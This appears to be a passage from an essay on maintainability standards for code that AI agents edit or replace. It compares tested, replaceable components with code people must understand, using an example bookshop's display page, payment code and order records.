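| Maintainable by agents | An agent can find the relevant code, change it and check the result | Internal tools and web applications that change often, with good tests and an engineer in charge |
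| Replaceable | A new version can take over without anyone noticing a difference they care about | One-off scripts, prototypes, and components with a fixed interface and thorough tests |

Code can meet one standard of maintainability and fail another. A tidy program without tests may be easy for its developers to change but risky to replace, because nothing records what a new version must do. A tangled file converter with thousands of sample inputs and outputs may be hard to edit but easy to replace. The standards for people and agents probably overlap a good deal, since both have to find the right code and both can miss a duplicate of it. They may differ on file length, because an agent can read a 10,000-line file in moments, though each reading costs money.

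A single product may need all three. The shop could let agents replace the page that displays its books at any time, but still require that a person can understand the code that charges customers. Its order records have to survive every rewrite, so their storage format needs more care than the program itself.

The right standard can also change over time. A prototype is replaceable on the day an agent writes it, but once customers use it, they start to rely on behaviour that nobody planned or tested. The shop can then replace it safely only if someone has written that behaviour down.
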